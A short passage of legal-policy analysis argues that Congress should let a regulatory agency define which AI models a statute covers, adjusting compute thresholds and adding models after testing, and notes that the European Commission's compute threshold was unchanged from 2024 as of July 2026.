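Congress can avoid most of this by expressly giving an agency the power to define the term. If the statute only lets the agency change a compute figure, the agency may be unable to fix the definition when compute stops being a useful measure. But a court might find that Congress had delegated too much of its power if the agency could regulate any model it chose. A safer statute would name the dangers it targets and let the agency choose the measures, raise or lower thresholds, and add a particular model after testing it.

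The European Commission already has most of these powers, but in July 2026 the compute threshold was still the one legislators chose in 2024.
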